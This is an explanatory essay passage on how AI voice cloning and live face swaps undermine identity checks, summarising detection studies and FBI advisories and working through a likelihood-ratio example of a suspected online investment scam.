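Recognising someone's voice used to be good evidence of who was calling. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested how reliable that evidence still is. They cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial tool, then asked 304 listeners whether pairs of clips came from the same person. The listeners did not know that some of the voices were clones.

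| Pair of clips | How often the median listener answered "same person" |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of the same person | 83% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11% |

If the only possible impostor is a human with a similar voice, recognising the voice has a likelihood ratio of roughly 100 ÷ 11, or 9. If the impostor has a clone of the voice, the ratio is about 100 ÷ 83, or 1.2, which is almost no evidence. Another 300 listeners, who knew that some clips were AI-generated, identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

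These listeners did not know the speakers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* points out that a clone may be less convincing to a partner or close friend, who knows the original voice very well. That familiarity may help in a calm conversation, but scammers often create an emergency. Arshad (2026) reports one such case in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, where a voice researcher warns that a familiar voice lowers our defences and recommends a family safe word.

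Brief training doesn't seem to help people recognise AI voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, listeners got no better at it after training, although their brains responded to the voices differently.

Suspicion also harms honest callers. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people 16 short scam-call recordings, eight spoken by humans and eight by generic AI voices. Most listeners took six of the AI recordings for human and five of the human recordings for AI. The experiment used only two human speakers and two AI voices, so the exact figures mean little, but it shows that listeners can easily mistake a real person for an AI in this kind of test.

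A live conversation no longer rules out a cloned voice either. According to *Expose Your Disguise (2026)*, software can now turn one person's speech into another's voice with a delay of less than a tenth of a second, which is shorter than the usual quarter-second gap between turns in conversation. So a quick, natural answer may still come from a person, but it doesn't show which person.

Video has the same weakness. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) warns that criminals use AI-generated video in live chats and send videos to "prove" that an online contact is a "real person". Even a genuine video call proves little about a stranger, who could show their own face and give a false name.

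Official advice is not entirely consistent on whether people can detect a cloned voice by listening. In its 2025 alert, the FBI tells people to listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words, but adds that a clone and the real voice "can sound nearly identical". Its advice to find a number independently and call back is much better, because it works however good the clone is.

### Tasks meant to expose a machine

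Another approach is to ask the caller to do something that cloning software handles badly. Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) tested 20 such tasks for phone calls in *PITCH*. They recorded 100 people speaking normally and doing tasks such as whispering or cupping a hand over their mouth. They then used software to convert each person's recordings into the others' voices, producing 1.6 million fakes.

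On a scale where 50% means guessing and 100% means perfect separation of real and fake recordings, the detection software scored 56% on ordinary speech and averaged 88.7% on the ten best tasks. Speaking over instrumental music (98%) and saying foreign words (97%) worked especially well, while clapping (51%) was little better than guessing.

On a smaller and harder set of recordings, people judged 72.6% correctly by ear. When software helped them and decided the cases they were unsure about, accuracy rose to 84.5%, slightly below the 87.7% the software achieved alone. People at home usually don't have such software. Mittal and colleagues designed the method mainly for call centres, and note that simple precautions such as calling back can often defeat an impostor posing as a relative.

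Tasks like these tend to stop working because they depend on weaknesses in current software. Six tasks that earlier researchers had found useful against an older voice converter were ineffective against the newer one that Mittal and colleagues used. Mittal and colleagues think their converter struggled with high-pitched speech partly because its training data contained few high-pitched voices. A developer could fix that by adding more recordings of such voices, perhaps just to make a better product. An attacker who learns which tasks people use has an extra reason to do so.

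The person who sets the task may not notice that it has stopped working, because a convincing whisper sounds the same whether most voice clones still fail the task or hardly any do.

The most recent test of live face swaps shows both the value of such tasks and this weakness. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) reports on 108 video sessions with six people. In 72 of them, software replaced the participant's face with someone else's. On the same kind of scale as before, a detector scored 87.8% when people held still and 98.8% when it combined its results over a random series of gestures.

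But covering part of the face, the kind of task that used to expose face swaps, made one tool's swaps harder to detect. The detector scored 84% against that tool when people did this and 91% when they held still. The tool had a setting that kept hands and other objects in front of the face looking natural. This may explain the drop, but Firc and colleagues did not test the tool with the setting off, so they cannot be sure.

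Their complete system wrongly accepted two of the 72 fakes and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. Passing it would therefore be strong evidence of an unaltered face, with a likelihood ratio of about 32, at least against these two tools. But the result depends on detection software, so it doesn't show how well someone watching a video call could spot a swap by eye.

Even if models stopped improving, a human worker could still step in to answer tasks set in a text chat, as with CAPTCHAs. Passing therefore shows only that a person was available at that moment.

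Calling back and using an agreed phrase remain useful for longer because they test what an impostor has access to. A better voice model does not give a swindler control of a daughter's phone or knowledge of her family's phrase. The swindler would have to steal that access separately for each target, which restores some of the effort that replies used to require.

### An investment tip after three weeks

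Suppose Maya has been exchanging friendly messages for three weeks with Daniel, who says he is an engineer at a firm in Rotterdam. They have no mutual acquaintances. Daniel now suggests she put $5,000 into a cryptocurrency platform he uses, and says she should earn 10%.

Daniel's investment suggestion is itself important evidence. Suppose Maya had thought him equally likely to be honest or an impostor. If 2% of honest new friends and 50% of impostors would recommend a particular investment within three weeks, the likelihood ratio is 0.04, and the probability that Daniel is honest falls from 50% to about 4%. The table shows how much each of five checks would raise or lower that probability, again using illustrative pass rates.

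| What Maya does | Honest friends who pass | Impostors who pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability Daniel is honest after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats for another week | 95% | 95% | 1 | 4% |
| Asks for a photo of his passport | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 2% |
| Has a video call with him | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 6% |
| Withdraws a small sum from the platform | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 5% |
| Finds the firm's number herself and reaches him there | 70% | 2% | 35 | 58% |

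The first four checks mostly prolong the conversation. The passport may even count against Daniel, because many honest people would hesitate to send one to someone they met online, while an impostor can send a fake. Passing several of these checks is little better evidence than passing one, since a gang that can arrange one can often arrange the others. Passing several may also make Daniel seem more honest than the evidence justifies, because of the probing effect.

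The call to his firm is far more informative, but 58% is still much too low for this decision. Maya gains $500 if the investment is genuine and loses $5,000 if it is a fraud, so she would need to be about 91% sure to break even on average. As with the Seattle nurse, a successful call is also no evidence that the investment advice is good.

Maya can learn more by checking the platform than by checking Daniel. She can look it up in a financial regulator's register, without using any link he has sent. If she finds a company with that name, she can ring the number in the register and ask whether the website is theirs, since a fraudster can use a registered company's name. The FBI says criminals use AI to produce polished websites and helpful chat assistants, so these are poor evidence that the platform is genuine.

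If the platform is not in the register, Maya can refuse to invest without deciding whether Daniel is sincere. The FBI's advice is simpler. It recommends not sending money or cryptocurrency to people you have met only online. Maya loses little by following this advice even if Daniel is honest, because she can invest through a registered company she has chosen herself.

If he responded to being refused the $5,000 with pressure or hurt feelings, that would be a further warning. Accepting the refusal politely would not prove much, because a patient swindler can do that too and try again a month later.

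### The cost to honest strangers

All this makes life harder for honest strangers. Suppose 30% of them, but only 1% of impostors, can offer an introduction from someone the reader knows well. An introduction would then have a likelihood ratio of 30, while the lack of one would lower the probability that a stranger is honest only from 50% to 41%. Yet a reader who answered only strangers with introductions would turn away 70% of the honest ones.

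The people turned away would often be those who most need new contacts, such as a recent immigrant or someone with a rare illness looking for others who have it. Other checks exclude some of the same people. A freelancer has no company switchboard to call, and a refugee may have no local public record.

Readers can reduce this burden by checking a correspondent's identity only when the correspondent asks for something risky. Two people comparing the side effects of a medicine have little to lose if one of them is using a false name. The people impersonating officials in the FBI's 2025 alert, however, asked for login codes, copies of passports, money transfers and introductions to other people. Requests like these are worth checking however pleasant the correspondence has been.

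Honest strangers can also make it easier for others to rely on what they say without trusting them. For example, someone who warns against taking a medicine with grapefruit juice can suggest that the reader check with a pharmacist.
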